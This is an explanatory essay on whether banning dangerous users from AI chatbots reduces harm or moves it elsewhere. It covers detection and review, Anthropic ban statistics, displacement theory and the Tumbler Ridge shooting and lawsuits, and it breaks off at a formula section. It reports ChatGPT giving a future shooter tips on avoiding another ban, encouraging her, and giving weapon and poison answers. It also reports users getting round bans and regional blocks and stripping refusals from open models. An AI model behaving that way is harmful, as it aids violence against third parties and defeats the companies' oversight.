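# Does banning dangerous users from AI services reduce harm or move it elsewhere?

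## How AI companies ban users, and what displacement means

When an AI company bans a user, it permanently closes their account. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, ban users for many reasons, some of which have little to do with danger. Anthropic, for instance, bans people who sign up from a country it does not serve. Public argument centers on the smaller group who appear to be planning violence, looking for sexual images of children, writing malware or running covert propaganda.

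Closing an account ends one person's access to one product, but it doesn't necessarily reduce the total amount of harm. The person may give up, or they may open another account under a borrowed name or take the same request to a model that nobody monitors. In the last two cases, the ban has moved the harm and perhaps hidden it from the only people who had noticed it. Judging a ban requires comparing what happened with what the same person would have done if the company had left the account alone. Nobody can observe that alternative directly, and the company often loses sight of the person once it bans them.

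### From flag to ban

OpenAI trains its models to refuse requests for help with violence, but a refusal leaves the account open. A second system, described in OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 28, 2026), determines what happens to the account.

Banning starts with software that scans conversations and behavior at scale. Classifiers sort text into categories such as "threat" and "no threat", and reasoning models can weigh longer passages. Hash-matching compares the digital fingerprint of an uploaded file with those of known illegal images, and blocklists catch items that someone has already listed. A message may look harmless on its own but not in context, so OpenAI also looks for signs that build up within a long chat or across several. In a 2025 report on scams, cyberattacks and influence campaigns, covered in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for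 Misuse*, the company had likewise said that its investigators give more weight to patterns of behavior than to isolated prompts.

Trained staff then read what the software has flagged, partly because even an accurate detector can flag far more harmless people than dangerous ones. Suppose 1,000 of a service's 100 million users are planning an attack, and a detector catches 90 percent of them but wrongly flags one in a thousand of everyone else. With these invented numbers, it flags 900 planners and about 100,000 harmless people, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. Novelists, history students and people frightened by the news all write about violence. OpenAI's reviewers look at the surrounding conversation and the user's past behavior. They can dismiss the flag, pass it up for closer examination, or conclude that the user broke the rules or may hurt someone.

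For some violations, OpenAI sends a warning, and it may close the account of a user who ignores it, according to the company's help page on deactivated accounts. It can also pause an account temporarily. *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (Reuters, 2026) describes pauses for users whose chats keep returning to violence. When reviewers find an offense that merits a ban, the company aims to cut off access immediately. Less often, it makes a referral, which means passing the case to someone outside the company, such as the police or a parent. Most bans, including most bans for violence, involve no referral. OpenAI notifies police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others, and its reviewers may find such a risk even if the user never named a target, a weapon or a date.

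The banned person learns that the company noticed them, but in most cases nobody else does.

After a ban, OpenAI may close the person's other accounts and take steps to "detect and stop the opening of new accounts". It does not explain in the statement how it recognizes people who return under a new name, or how often it succeeds. It does not always succeed. The attacker in the February 2026 mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, had opened a second ChatGPT account after a ban. Finally, users can appeal a ban or a warning through a link in the notification email, according to OpenAI's *Why did I receive a warning about my account*.

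Anthropic's process is similar in outline but differs in ways that may affect how a banned person reacts. Its detectors are mostly versions of Claude, each prompted or trained to spot one type of violation, and the company can run several at once during a conversation. It also uses hash-matching for uploaded images and reports from users, according to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026). OpenAI stresses zero tolerance for people who use its tools to assist violence, while Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists broader and more bureaucratic grounds for a ban: repeated violations of the usage policy, creating an account from an unsupported location, and breaching the terms of service. Business customers who build on Claude through its programming interface get warnings once violations across their whole account pass a threshold. A banned Claude user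 can still log in to appeal, delete the account and, with some restrictions, download their data, which makes it easier to continue a half-finished project elsewhere.

### Who gets banned

Banned users want very different things from a chatbot, and there is no reason to expect them all to respond to a ban in the same way. There is little direct evidence about what they do next, so most of what follows is inference from their aims and circumstances.

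Someone considering violence may use a chatbot as a confidant as much as a source of information. Pearl (2026), in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, observes that most of the sinister help chatbots have allegedly given so far amounts to general advice and encouragement. If the person was getting encouragement, a ban takes it away, perhaps when the intention would have faded anyway. The ban might also leave an isolated person angrier, with the plan intact and one fewer observer. The effect depends heavily on whether anyone else knows about the plan.

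People who seek child sexual abuse material tend to keep seeking it. OpenAI now responds with a warning, then possibly a pause, and permanently removes users for repeated violations, according to EconoTimes' *ChatGPT May Warn Over CSAM Requests; Repeated Violations Could End Accounts* (2026). The threat of criminal investigation probably matters more to these users than losing a chatbot. Anthropic's reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearinghouse for such cases, suggest another reason why the ban itself may change little. Of 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026, 12,614 came from hash matches, meaning the images were already in a database of known abuse material. Those users had got the images elsewhere, and closing their Claude accounts does not cut off that source. Users who want newly generated images, however, have a strong motive to look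 for a model they can run privately.

A ban raises the cost of doing business for criminals who are after money. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) examined 832 accounts the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 67.3 percent had used AI to write malware, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). Fraudsters tend to work in groups and mix tools. One network in Cambodia posed as a dating agency to trap young men in Indonesia, combining hand-typed ChatGPT prompts with an automated chatbot, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). People like these will presumably return if a new account costs less than it earns, and switch tools if another is nearly as good. A ban that makes returning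 expensive could deter some of them.

Operators who work for a government still have their assignment after a ban. *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026) describes a cluster of accounts that OpenAI traced to China, whose operators used ChatGPT to write comments and draw cartoons against American technology policy. They were already reaching the service through VPNs, software that disguises where a connection comes from, so they had practice getting around barriers before the ban. In August 2026 OpenAI banned Russian accounts that promoted a supposed think tank in Israel. The operation also had a website of copied academic work and an index that rated countries' "sovereignty" in Russia's favor, and all of that could continue without ChatGPT. Publicity may hurt such a campaign more than the ban does. OpenAI named the front organization in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*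 (2026), though it judged that the campaign's audience had been small to begin with.

Organized groups may also lose less from a ban because they already use several services before one of them bans them. Gizmodo mentions a Russian operation that used ChatGPT to write prompts for other companies' video models. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* cites a study that found terrorist groups using every major chatbot.

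### Bans over poison and bioweapon questions

People who ask about biological weapons are the hardest group to assess. The best-known episode became public on July 25, 2026, when the Wall Street Journal reported that in or after the summer of 2025, hundreds of users worldwide had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons, and that many had received workable answers. CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) lists ricin, the spraying of pathogens and a vaccine-resistant measles strain among the topics. OpenAI told the Journal that most of the queries concerned poisons.

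The newspaper relied on current and former employees of AI companies, policy advisers and weapons researchers. Biology and terrorism experts later reviewed the exchanges and judged some of the answers "deadly accurate", according to Pearl. Employees thought a high-school biology student could have followed some of the guides. OpenAI had rated GPT-5, which it released that summer, as high-risk for this reason, and it lowered the rating in the fall, according to The Decoder.

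OpenAI banned the users but did not tell the authorities, and the law did not require it to. The company says it refers such queries to police when it considers them a credible real-world danger, which implies that it judged these cases to fall short. It may have been right. The few hundred people who asked about ricin could have included crime writers, bored teenagers, people testing the model's limits and someone with a grudge against a relative, and the published accounts don't show how many there were of each.

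Some of the users in this episode already had their answer before they were banned, and closing their accounts could not undo that. When a user wants knowledge rather than continuing service, a ban works only if it comes before the useful reply or if the project needs many more such replies. OpenAI informed nobody, so no outsider was in a position to notice if a banned user carried on. These accounts led to no publicly known attack, but that is weak evidence that the bans worked, since most of the users may never have intended one.

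Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Five of its case studies concern researchers who used Claude for advanced biology that could serve peaceful or military ends, according to FOX Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. These trained scientists had evaded the company's regional blocks and disguised the purpose of their work. A ban may slow such people down by taking away a skilled assistant for a long project, but they have the expertise to continue without it.

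### How many bans, and how many mistakes

Anthropic publishes totals every six months on its Transparency Hub. The table combines figures from Anthropic (2025) and from the January and July updates by Anthropic (2026). The last column is calculated from those figures.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned on appeal | Overturned, as share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
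| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Bans rose almost eightfold from one half-year to the next, but this doesn't show an eightfold rise in dangerous people. The hub gives no breakdown by reason, so a would-be bomber and a customer in an unsupported country count the same. Part of the growth may also come from bans on broader grounds. In August 2025 the company described its enforcement as a response to breaches of the usage policy, and by January 2026 it had added breaches of the terms of service and the rules on supported regions. The total also counts accounts rather than people, so a spammer with a thousand banned accounts adds a thousand to it.

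Customers whose use broke Anthropic's rules brought in an estimated 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to the company's filing for a share sale, as summarized in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). Stricter enforcement therefore costs the company sales, and some rule-breakers are substantial paying customers.

OpenAI publishes less. Its *Trust & transparency* page has figures for government data requests and child-safety reports (126,597 of the latter in the first half of 2026) but no total for banned accounts. By October 2025, the company had disrupted more than 40 networks since it began issuing threat reports in February 2024, but this count includes only cases its investigators chose to write up. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report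 in 2027. Both companies' pages lack the figures that would help measure displacement: how many banned people came back, how many of those the company caught again, and how many bans it made for violence or weapons.

Appeals figures are the best public evidence on wrongful bans. Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans in six months, and the share of appeals that succeeded tripled as the number of bans grew. At 11.4 million bans in half a year, or about 63,000 a day, staff seem unlikely to have read each case closely beforehand. The number of wrongful bans that were never reversed is unknown. If people who never appealed had been wrongly banned as often as those who did, the total would be about 1.2 million. The true figure is probably well below that, because people who know they did nothing wrong have more reason to appeal, though some will have signed up with a competitor instead.

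A mistaken ban can also affect people other than the banned user. Anthropic sometimes puts a whole organization on hold over unusual activity, and members whose own accounts are in good standing then have to ask for a review.

The biology cases show a subtler kind of error. According to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Anthropic withheld the scientists' names partly because it was unsure of their aims, but still banned them. The bans were correct under the rules because the scientists had dodged the regional blocks. It is unknown whether the bans stopped anything dangerous, and an appeal would not settle this because it tests whether the user broke a rule. A company could have a very low rate of overturned bans and still be removing mostly harmless people.

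### What displacement means

Criminologists faced this problem long before chatbots existed. If police patrol one street heavily and burglaries there fall, the burglars may have stopped, or they may be working two streets away. Displacement means that a measure prevents harm in one place, but the harm then occurs in another place, by another method or at another time. The neighboring streets may also become safer, perhaps because burglars overestimate how far the patrols reach. Criminologists call this a diffusion of benefits.

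Applied to AI accounts, the terms look like this:

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement by place | The same harm occurs in another venue | A banned scammer writes the same messages with another company's chatbot |
| Displacement by method | The offender reaches the same end by other means | A banned malware writer buys ready-made code from a criminal forum |
| Displacement by time | The offender waits | A propaganda team goes quiet for a month after its ban, then resumes |
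| Displacement by target | The offender picks different victims | Without a chatbot to translate, a fraudster turns to victims who speak his own language |
| Displacement by offender | Somebody else takes over | An agency hands a banned employee's task to a colleague |
| Ban evasion | A banned person returns to the same service under a new or borrowed account | A banned user signs up again with a relative's phone number |
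| Migration | A banned person moves to a different service or model | A banned user downloads an open-weight model, one that runs on the user's own computer outside the developer's view |
| Diffusion of benefits | Harm also falls in places the measure did not target | Members of a fraud ring see a partner lose his account and stop using AI on every service |

Displacement refers to harm that moves elsewhere after a ban, whereas ban evasion and migration refer to where the user goes. A novelist who is wrongly banned and switches to a competitor has migrated without displacing any harm. A would-be attacker who never uses a chatbot again may still carry out the attack using information from a library book, which is displacement by method without migration. Even a perfect count of returning or departing users would therefore not measure displacement. Harm that follows ban evasion is hard to classify,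 because little has changed except the name on the account, and it could equally be described as a failure of the ban.

Displacement is also a matter of degree. For example, bans might cut the frauds a group commits using one service from 100 a month to 40. If the group then commits 45 extra frauds by other routes, three quarters of the 60 frauds have moved elsewhere and the real reduction is 15. If the bans also deter other criminals from committing 10 frauds, the reduction is 25. The company would see a fall of 60 in its logs in both cases, and also if all 60 frauds had moved to a model that nobody monitors.

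Counting incidents doesn't measure how severe each one is. A fraudster who moves to a weaker model after a ban may write clumsier messages and deceive fewer people, so bans can reduce harm somewhat even if every banned fraudster moves to another service. With violence, a ban can increase harm even if it leads to fewer attacks, because one attack prepared where the company can't see it may do more harm than many abandoned attacks would have done.

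## A ban, a second account and a mass shooting: the Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025, OpenAI banned the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia, over conversations about gun violence. It did not tell the police. On February 10, 2026, she killed eight people and then herself. She had kept using ChatGPT through a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the attack. Companies usually don't disclose what happens after a ban, but lawsuits, government pressure and published conversations have made some of it public in this case.

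### The ban and the second account

After an automated flag and a human review, OpenAI closed Van Rootselaar's account for breaking its rules. It did not make a referral because it saw no "credible and imminent planning", which was its threshold, its vice president of global policy later explained in a letter to the Canadian government (O'Leary, 2026).

According to an April 2026 investigation by the American magazine Mother Jones, a group of OpenAI employees debated whether to alert the police, and company leaders then decided the case did not warrant it. OpenAI has said it weighs the risk of violence against users' privacy and the distress that unnecessary police involvement can cause.

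The attack came eight months after the ban, so OpenAI may have been right in June that no attack was imminent. But a threat can become imminent later, and a company that has closed the account can't easily notice the change.

The second account could have given OpenAI another chance to act. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, Van Rootselaar created the account after the ban and kept talking to ChatGPT, and the company didn't know until after the shooting. OpenAI already had a system for spotting banned users who return, but O'Leary concedes in the letter that it missed Van Rootselaar. The letter doesn't explain how, or give the date she opened the account. The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026) describes the second account as one that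 "remained active" when OpenAI removed the first. If it already existed in June, OpenAI failed to link two open accounts rather than failing to screen a new sign-up.

On February 10, Van Rootselaar killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then went to the local secondary school and killed five students and an educational assistant. The attack injured 27 other people.

OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) two days later. The public learned of the ban on February 20, when the Wall Street Journal reported the staff debate and OpenAI confirmed that it had closed the account without referring it to the police (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting*, 2026). The company found the second account only after the shooter's name became public, and then gave it to the police.

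Canadian ministers met OpenAI on February 24, and O'Leary's letter followed two days later. Its most important admission was that OpenAI would have referred the June 2025 account to the police if it had found the account at the time of the letter. By then the company had loosened its referral criteria, so a user did not have to name a target, weapon or date. OpenAI also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, local sources of help for users in distress, better detection of people who return after a ban, and periodic checks on the thresholds for its automated detectors.

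O'Leary dates the work on the new criteria to "several months ago", which probably puts it before the attack. The letter does not mention any review of people OpenAI had banned under the old criteria. Such a review might have brought Van Rootselaar's case up again in time to act.

### What she reportedly used ChatGPT for

In September 2026, Mother Jones published what it said were Van Rootselaar's conversations with ChatGPT. *OpenAI Tried to Hide ChatGPT Giving Extremely Specific Advice* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), a summary of the investigation, reports that she had talked with the chatbot about mass violence for months before the attack and seems to have treated it as a close confidant. Mother Jones also reported that ChatGPT had advised her on getting around its safeguards. This included tips on avoiding another ban, according to MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided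 the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026). In November, Mother Jones reported further exchanges in which the chatbot encouraged her.

If these reports are right, the ban at most interrupted the harmful use. It may also have made her more careful, since she now knew the company was monitoring users.

The reports warrant some caution. The September article does not disclose its sources, as The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026) points out, and the magazine's parent organization has sued OpenAI over copyright. However, the judge in the shooting lawsuits has since written that media coverage had already made many of the conversations public, which suggests that at least some of the published excerpts are genuine.

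### The lawsuits

The mother of a 12-year-old wounded in the shooting sued OpenAI in British Columbia's Supreme Court in March 2026 (Patriquin, 2026, *Mother of 12-year-old Tumbler Ridge shooting victim sues OpenAI*). In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient" (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*). Days later, the families of seven victims filed suits in federal court in Northern California, accusing OpenAI of negligence and of aiding and abetting the shooting (Sagan, 2026, *Tumbler Ridge victims' families sue OpenAI*).

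Thirty more people who were at the shooting, including students, teachers and a principal, sued on September 2. Eby blamed OpenAI for walking away from mediation (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*). On September 21, the province announced its own suit (Mall, 2026, *B.C. is filing lawsuit against OpenAI in California*). The local school district also sued, and by mid-November OpenAI faced 41 suits in the California court (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*).

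Neither side disputes that OpenAI flagged the account, banned it, did not call the police and missed the second account. They disagree about what happened inside the company and what it owed to people who weren't its users.

| Question | OpenAI's position | The plaintiffs' allegations |
|---|---|---|
| Did the June 2025 conversations call for a referral? | They did not meet the threshold at the time, though they would today | Two employees who reviewed the account saw a credible threat of serious harm and recommended contacting Canadian authorities |
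| Who decided against it? | Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, was not involved, and the investigators do not report to him | Lehane, whose team handles public relations, or someone under him overruled the safety team, and Altman approved |
| Why? | Politics and public relations played no part | Executives put the company's image ahead of public safety |
| Did OpenAI have a duty to warn? | No. California's rule for psychotherapists covers neither the company nor its chatbot | Yes. ChatGPT played a therapist-like role for some users, including Van Rootselaar |
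| Is OpenAI liable for ChatGPT's replies? | No. The First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots as it does books and video games | Yes. ChatGPT engaged with her violent fantasies before the attack |

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, made the denials in the table about Lehane and the company's motives. In his statement, as Bond quotes it, he does not address whether the reviewers recommended a referral. That question matters more for judging the ban than who overruled whom, because it bears on whether trained staff could recognize the danger from the chats alone.

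OpenAI filed dozens of motions to dismiss the suits in September, according to Weichel's *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (2026), and asked again on November 18. It has also argued that Canadian courts should hear the cases because the police officers, mental-health providers, school officials and much of the evidence about causation are in British Columbia (MLex, *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada*, 2026). The plaintiffs reply that nearly everyone who reviewed the account was based in California, and that British Columbia's wrongful-death rules could leave some families with very little compensation.

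On December 3, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused OpenAI's request to keep all the chat logs secret. She ordered their release on December 8, except for conversations about weapons and explosives, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The ruling does not settle liability. The logs may show when Van Rootselaar opened the second account and whether the ban changed how she used ChatGPT.

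OpenAI is also resisting disclosure in Canada. British Columbia's privacy commissioner opened an investigation in June and ordered the company in September to hand over information about its policies and its chatbot's interactions with the shooter. In October, OpenAI asked the province's Supreme Court to review that order, according to La Presse Canadienne's *OpenAI conteste une décision concernant la tuerie de Tumbler Ridge* (2026).

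### How far one case generalizes

The case shows that a ban can fail to keep someone off even the same product, and that a company can lose track of someone who had alarmed its staff. It gives little idea of how often this happens. The public knows about this ban because an attack followed it. If a banned person gives up a plan, there is no attack or lawsuit, and usually no news story.

To use invented numbers, suppose that OpenAI bans 1,000 people in a year over violent conversations, and one of them later carries out an attack. The bans may have stopped four others from attacking, or they may have stopped nobody. In either case, an outsider would see one attack by a banned user.

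Threat assessors know of other people who got past bans. One told Mother Jones that subjects often "work around an account ban and keep going" on various platforms. In one recent case, a person evaded a ban, used a chatbot to produce threatening material quickly, and sent it to victims from at least ten email accounts. Tumbler Ridge is therefore unlikely to be an isolated case. But threat assessors mostly meet the people who kept going, so their experience can't show how common evasion is either.

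### Three counterfactuals

The debate about the case mixes up three alternatives to what OpenAI did: no ban, a ban plus a call to the police, and a ban that Van Rootselaar could not have evaded. The lawsuits are mostly about the second, and OpenAI's promise to catch returning users is about the third.

The ban probably made little difference to the help she got, because she regained access through a second account after an interruption of unknown length. It may have had more effect on what OpenAI could notice. If she had kept using one account, a reviewer responding to a new flag could have read the June conversations alongside the later ones.

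That would have helped only if OpenAI's detectors had raised a new flag and someone had acted on it. Since OpenAI says it was unaware of the second account, its detectors either missed months of reportedly violent conversation or raised flags that nobody connected with her. They might have failed on the original account too. And if OpenAI had left that account open without watching it more closely, it would have knowingly continued to serve someone whose conversations had alarmed its staff.

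A referral would have warned the police eight months before the attack, and they already had other information about the shooter. Mother Jones reports that officers had gone to her home in 2023 after she started a fire while on hallucinogenic mushrooms. They had also once confiscated guns from the home and later returned them. She had a history of suicidal thoughts and involuntary hospitalization. Police who knew some of this might have taken the conversations more seriously than reviewers who could see only the chats, and they might have searched the house again or pressed for treatment.

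The same history also gives reason for doubt, because none of those earlier contacts prevented the attack. The guns she used were not the ones the police had seized, and any action they took in June would have had to stay effective until February. Michael German, a former FBI agent, told the magazine that police have in many cases failed to respond properly to a report, and that this kind of monitoring produces "lots of false alarms". Eby has said that OpenAI appeared to have had a chance to prevent the deaths. Mother Jones considers this difficult to know, which seems the better reading of the public evidence. Much of the evidence that could reduce the uncertainty, such as what local officers knew and how they handled similar reports, is in British Columbia.

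If OpenAI had kept her off ChatGPT for good, the product could not have helped or encouraged her after June. How much difference that would have made depends on how easily she could have replaced it. A source in Canadian law enforcement told Mother Jones that the ban looked like an attempt to limit corporate risk and let the person "go use some alternative chatbot". Switching might have been easy for her, since she had already started afresh on a second account that presumably held none of her earlier chats. She was also immersed in violent and extremist material elsewhere online. But another chatbot might have refused more firmly, and some people give up when a familiar service shuts them out. No public evidence shows what she would have done. Even a ban she could not evade would have left the police unaware of the June conversations.

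## Three views of what a ban achieves

After Tumbler Ridge, some of OpenAI's critics thought the ban was too easy to get around, some thought it pushed a dangerous person out of sight, and others objected mainly that nobody had called the police. These complaints reflect three views of what a ban does: it reduces harm, it moves harm elsewhere, or it matters much less than what the company does alongside it.

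Few people who hold these views were writing specifically about dangerous chatbot users. Some were writing about Islamic State supporters on Twitter, others about teenagers or hackers, and their arguments apply to AI bans to varying degrees. Someone can also hold more than one of the views, as OpenAI seems to.

### Bans reduce harm

J.M. Berger, a researcher on extremism, argued for bans about a decade ago, when Twitter began suspending supporters of the Islamic State (ISIS). He had "long railed against" the idea, held by many people, that the suspensions were whack-a-mole because anyone suspended could open a new account, according to Defense One's *Twitter Suspensions Are Muting Islamic State Messaging* (2016).

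Berger accepts that banned people come back, but argues that each return takes time and effort. He and his co-author Jonathon Morgan estimated that ISIS supporters were spending over 8 percent of their online activity on rebuilding their network, and thought they "were wearying of the battle with Twitter", according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. Finding old contacts left them less time for recruiting. *The Islamic State's Diminishing Returns on Twitter*, a later study by Berger and a colleague named Perez, found that repeated suspensions severely reduced the reach of the users Twitter targeted. An analyst writing for the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI, 2015) had "once believed that social media shutdowns were a waste of time" but changed their mind because of Berger's research.

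A banned ChatGPT user has no followers to lose, but does lose their chat history, anything the chatbot had stored about them, and perhaps the use of a phone number that the company now recognizes. These losses are trivial for someone who wants a single recipe, but they accumulate for a fraud ring that has to replace 200 accounts. They may also matter to someone who has spent months confiding in the chatbot, because a new account has none of that history.

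Some banned users won't try to return. Berger's subjects belonged to a movement whose members expected them back, but someone who typed violent fantasies alone has no such encouragement. OpenAI describes its bans for violence as "making clear they have crossed a line", and a person who was only drifting toward violence might stop out of fear or embarrassment.

Defenders of bans can also argue that a banned user's alternatives are less helpful. Andrea Ringrose, a threat assessment practitioner in Vancouver, told Mother Jones that with chatbots, vulnerable people can create a plan of action "they otherwise would have been incapable of assembling themselves". She wasn't arguing for bans, but if she is right, losing a capable chatbot should set some of these people back, provided that whatever they use next is less capable or refuses more often. That becomes less likely as freely available models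 improve.

### The argument from complicity

There is also a moral argument for bans that doesn't depend on what users do after they are banned. A gun dealer who suspects that a customer is planning a murder shouldn't keep selling him ammunition to monitor him. Likewise, a company that believes a user is dangerous shouldn't keep serving him, even if he would find another AI service.

Michael German, the former FBI agent, came close to this position when he told Mother Jones that if a company's product can encourage people to do harm, "you're participating in that harm, and you should be liable". He was arguing for legal liability, not bans, but a company that accepted his premise would have a strong reason to close a dangerous user's account.

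A shooting at Florida State University in April 2025 shows why this argument is strong. According to chat logs obtained by a local television station, the alleged gunman asked ChatGPT how to take the safety off a shotgun about three minutes before the shooting began, and it gave him a detailed answer. OpenAI says it identified his account after learning of the attack. If the company had flagged him weeks earlier and left the account open to watch him, ChatGPT would have given that answer to a man the company already suspected. That would be very hard to defend to the victims' families, even if watching suspects prevents more attacks on average than banning them.

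A company could leave a suspect's account open and keep watching him while the chatbot refuses anything dangerous, but chatbots don't always refuse. In spring 2026, a Mother Jones reporter twice asked ChatGPT how to keep a rifle from jamming. It gave detailed tips both times, the second time with encouragement, although the reporter had mentioned a plan to practice "shooting a lot of things in a short amount of time". A company that keeps a suspect's account open to watch him therefore accepts some risk of helping him.

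The argument justifies a company's decision to stop serving someone, but it doesn't show that the decision makes anyone safer. Outsiders also have difficulty telling whether a company is acting on principle or just limiting its legal risk. To the magazine's source in Canadian law enforcement, the Tumbler Ridge ban looked like an attempt to limit legal risk.

### Bans move harm out of sight

*Cybersecurity's Friendly Fire Problem*, from the computer security newsletter Resilient Cyber, states the opposing view most bluntly: "Restrictive security controls do not eliminate usage, they eliminate visibility." The idea comes from workplaces where an employer forbids ChatGPT, staff keep using it through personal accounts, and the security team no longer knows what they are pasting into it.

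The newsletter applies the same reasoning to the US government's suspension of access to Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find unknown flaws in software and carry out simulated attacks. Hackers could instead use GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, train away its refusals, and run it where no company keeps a log and "there is no account to ban". The newsletter also reports a prediction that underground businesses will rent out such models to people who can't run them themselves, much as criminals already sell malware.

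Its main evidence for the value of visibility is a Chinese state-sponsored spying campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025. The hackers used Claude against roughly 30 targets. Because they were working on Anthropic's systems, the company could trace the operation, warn the affected organizations and coordinate with the authorities. Anthropic could not have detected the campaign if the hackers had used a private model.

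This is a strong argument for keeping attackers where someone can see them, but a weaker argument against bans, because Anthropic banned these hackers once it found them. The case suggests that a company should sometimes watch an operation long enough to understand it before closing the accounts.

Michael Geist, a Canadian law professor, argues in *Government Has a Choice* (2026) against Canadian proposals to keep children off chatbots. He expects that a teenager who can't use ChatGPT or Claude will probably turn to a model running on a laptop or to "offshore services with no safety teams at all". The big companies direct suicidal users to help and have reputations to protect. A teenager who leaves them loses those protections, even if nobody at the company would ever have read the chats.

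Geist and Resilient Cyber write about bans affecting teenagers and office workers, not dangerous individuals. These groups mostly want a chatbot for ordinary purposes, feel little shame about it and have friends who can show them a substitute, so they are likely to look for one. A person banned for violent chats may be more determined, or may have been acting on an impulse that soon passes. Evidence about teenagers and office workers doesn't show which is more common.

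The ISIS takedowns are a closer comparison in this respect, and researchers did complain of losing sight of people. After Telegram removed most of the group's channels in November 2019, a researcher writing in Just Security regretted the loss of conversations that had helped outsiders understand ISIS. The group soon began to reappear on other platforms. Twitter's suspensions had also cut counterterrorism analysts off from useful information, according to Little Atoms, although Berger and Morgan still judged the suspensions beneficial overall. Both sides could therefore agree that bans reduced visibility but disagree about how much that mattered.

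### A ban alone wastes the warning

When someone posts a threat on social media, friends, classmates and strangers can see it and report it. Mother Jones points out that usually only the company can see a chatbot conversation. An OpenAI reviewer may therefore be the only person who learns that a user is thinking about an attack, and banning the user does not by itself alert anyone else.

Elliot Taylor runs ThroughLine, a New Zealand startup that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have hired to direct users in crisis to helplines. When a person discloses a crisis and the AI "shuts down the conversation, no one knows that happened", he says in Reuters' *Crisis contractor for OpenAI, Anthropic eyes a move to combat extremism* (2026), and the person may still have no support. He also warns that governments could make matters more dangerous by pressing companies to cut off users who raise sensitive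 subjects. Taylor has a commercial interest because he sells an alternative to cutting people off, but his point holds for any company that closes an account and does nothing more.

In Canada, criticism has focused more on OpenAI's failure to alert the police than on the ban. Two weeks after the Tumbler Ridge attack, Taylor Owen and Helen Hayes, who work on technology policy at McGill University, urged the government in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (2026) to bring chatbots under a planned online safety law. They objected that OpenAI had "banned the account and never contacted police". Sam Altman's apology, quoted in The Equity's *OpenAI sends its ‘deepest condolences’* (2026), was also for the failure to alert the police, not for the ban.

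A threat assessment leader in American law enforcement told Mother Jones that companies worry about a person, then talk themselves out of reporting because the report might be wrong. By then "they've got the concern documented", and if the person later kills people, the record will show that the company saw the danger and did not report it.

People who agree that a ban isn't enough still disagree about what to add. Police can search a house or take away guns, which a counselor can't do, but a counselor may be better placed to help someone who hasn't committed a crime and would react badly to an officer at the door. Taylor says any alerts to the authorities would have to account for the risk of provoking the person. Simply adding a helpline number to a ban notice, however, might achieve nothing. Henry Fraser, an AI researcher at Queensland University of Technology, told Reuters that the success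 of ThroughLine's planned service for users drawn to extremism may depend on "how good are follow-up mechanisms".

OpenAI has moved some way toward this view while continuing to ban people. Since July 2026 it has notified parents with linked accounts when it closes a teenager's account over violence, and it reported more than 200 police referrals in the third quarter, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI's warnings to people who look for sexual images of children also point them toward help, and that specialist support stays available while their accounts are paused.

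More referral also has drawbacks. If people believe a chatbot may report them, those frightened by their own thoughts may stop mentioning them, and then neither a counselor nor a reviewer will hear about those thoughts. The Tyee (2026) notes that nobody has studied this chilling effect. Geist fears that requiring companies to monitor and report what users type would lead to "widespread corporate surveillance" of conversations people reasonably expect to be private. His position shows that someone can believe bans displace harm without wanting companies to watch users more closely.

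### The disagreement in one formula

Much of this disagreement fits into a single formula. Take all the people a company is about to ban, and set the total harm they would cause with open, unwatched accounts at 1. After the ban:

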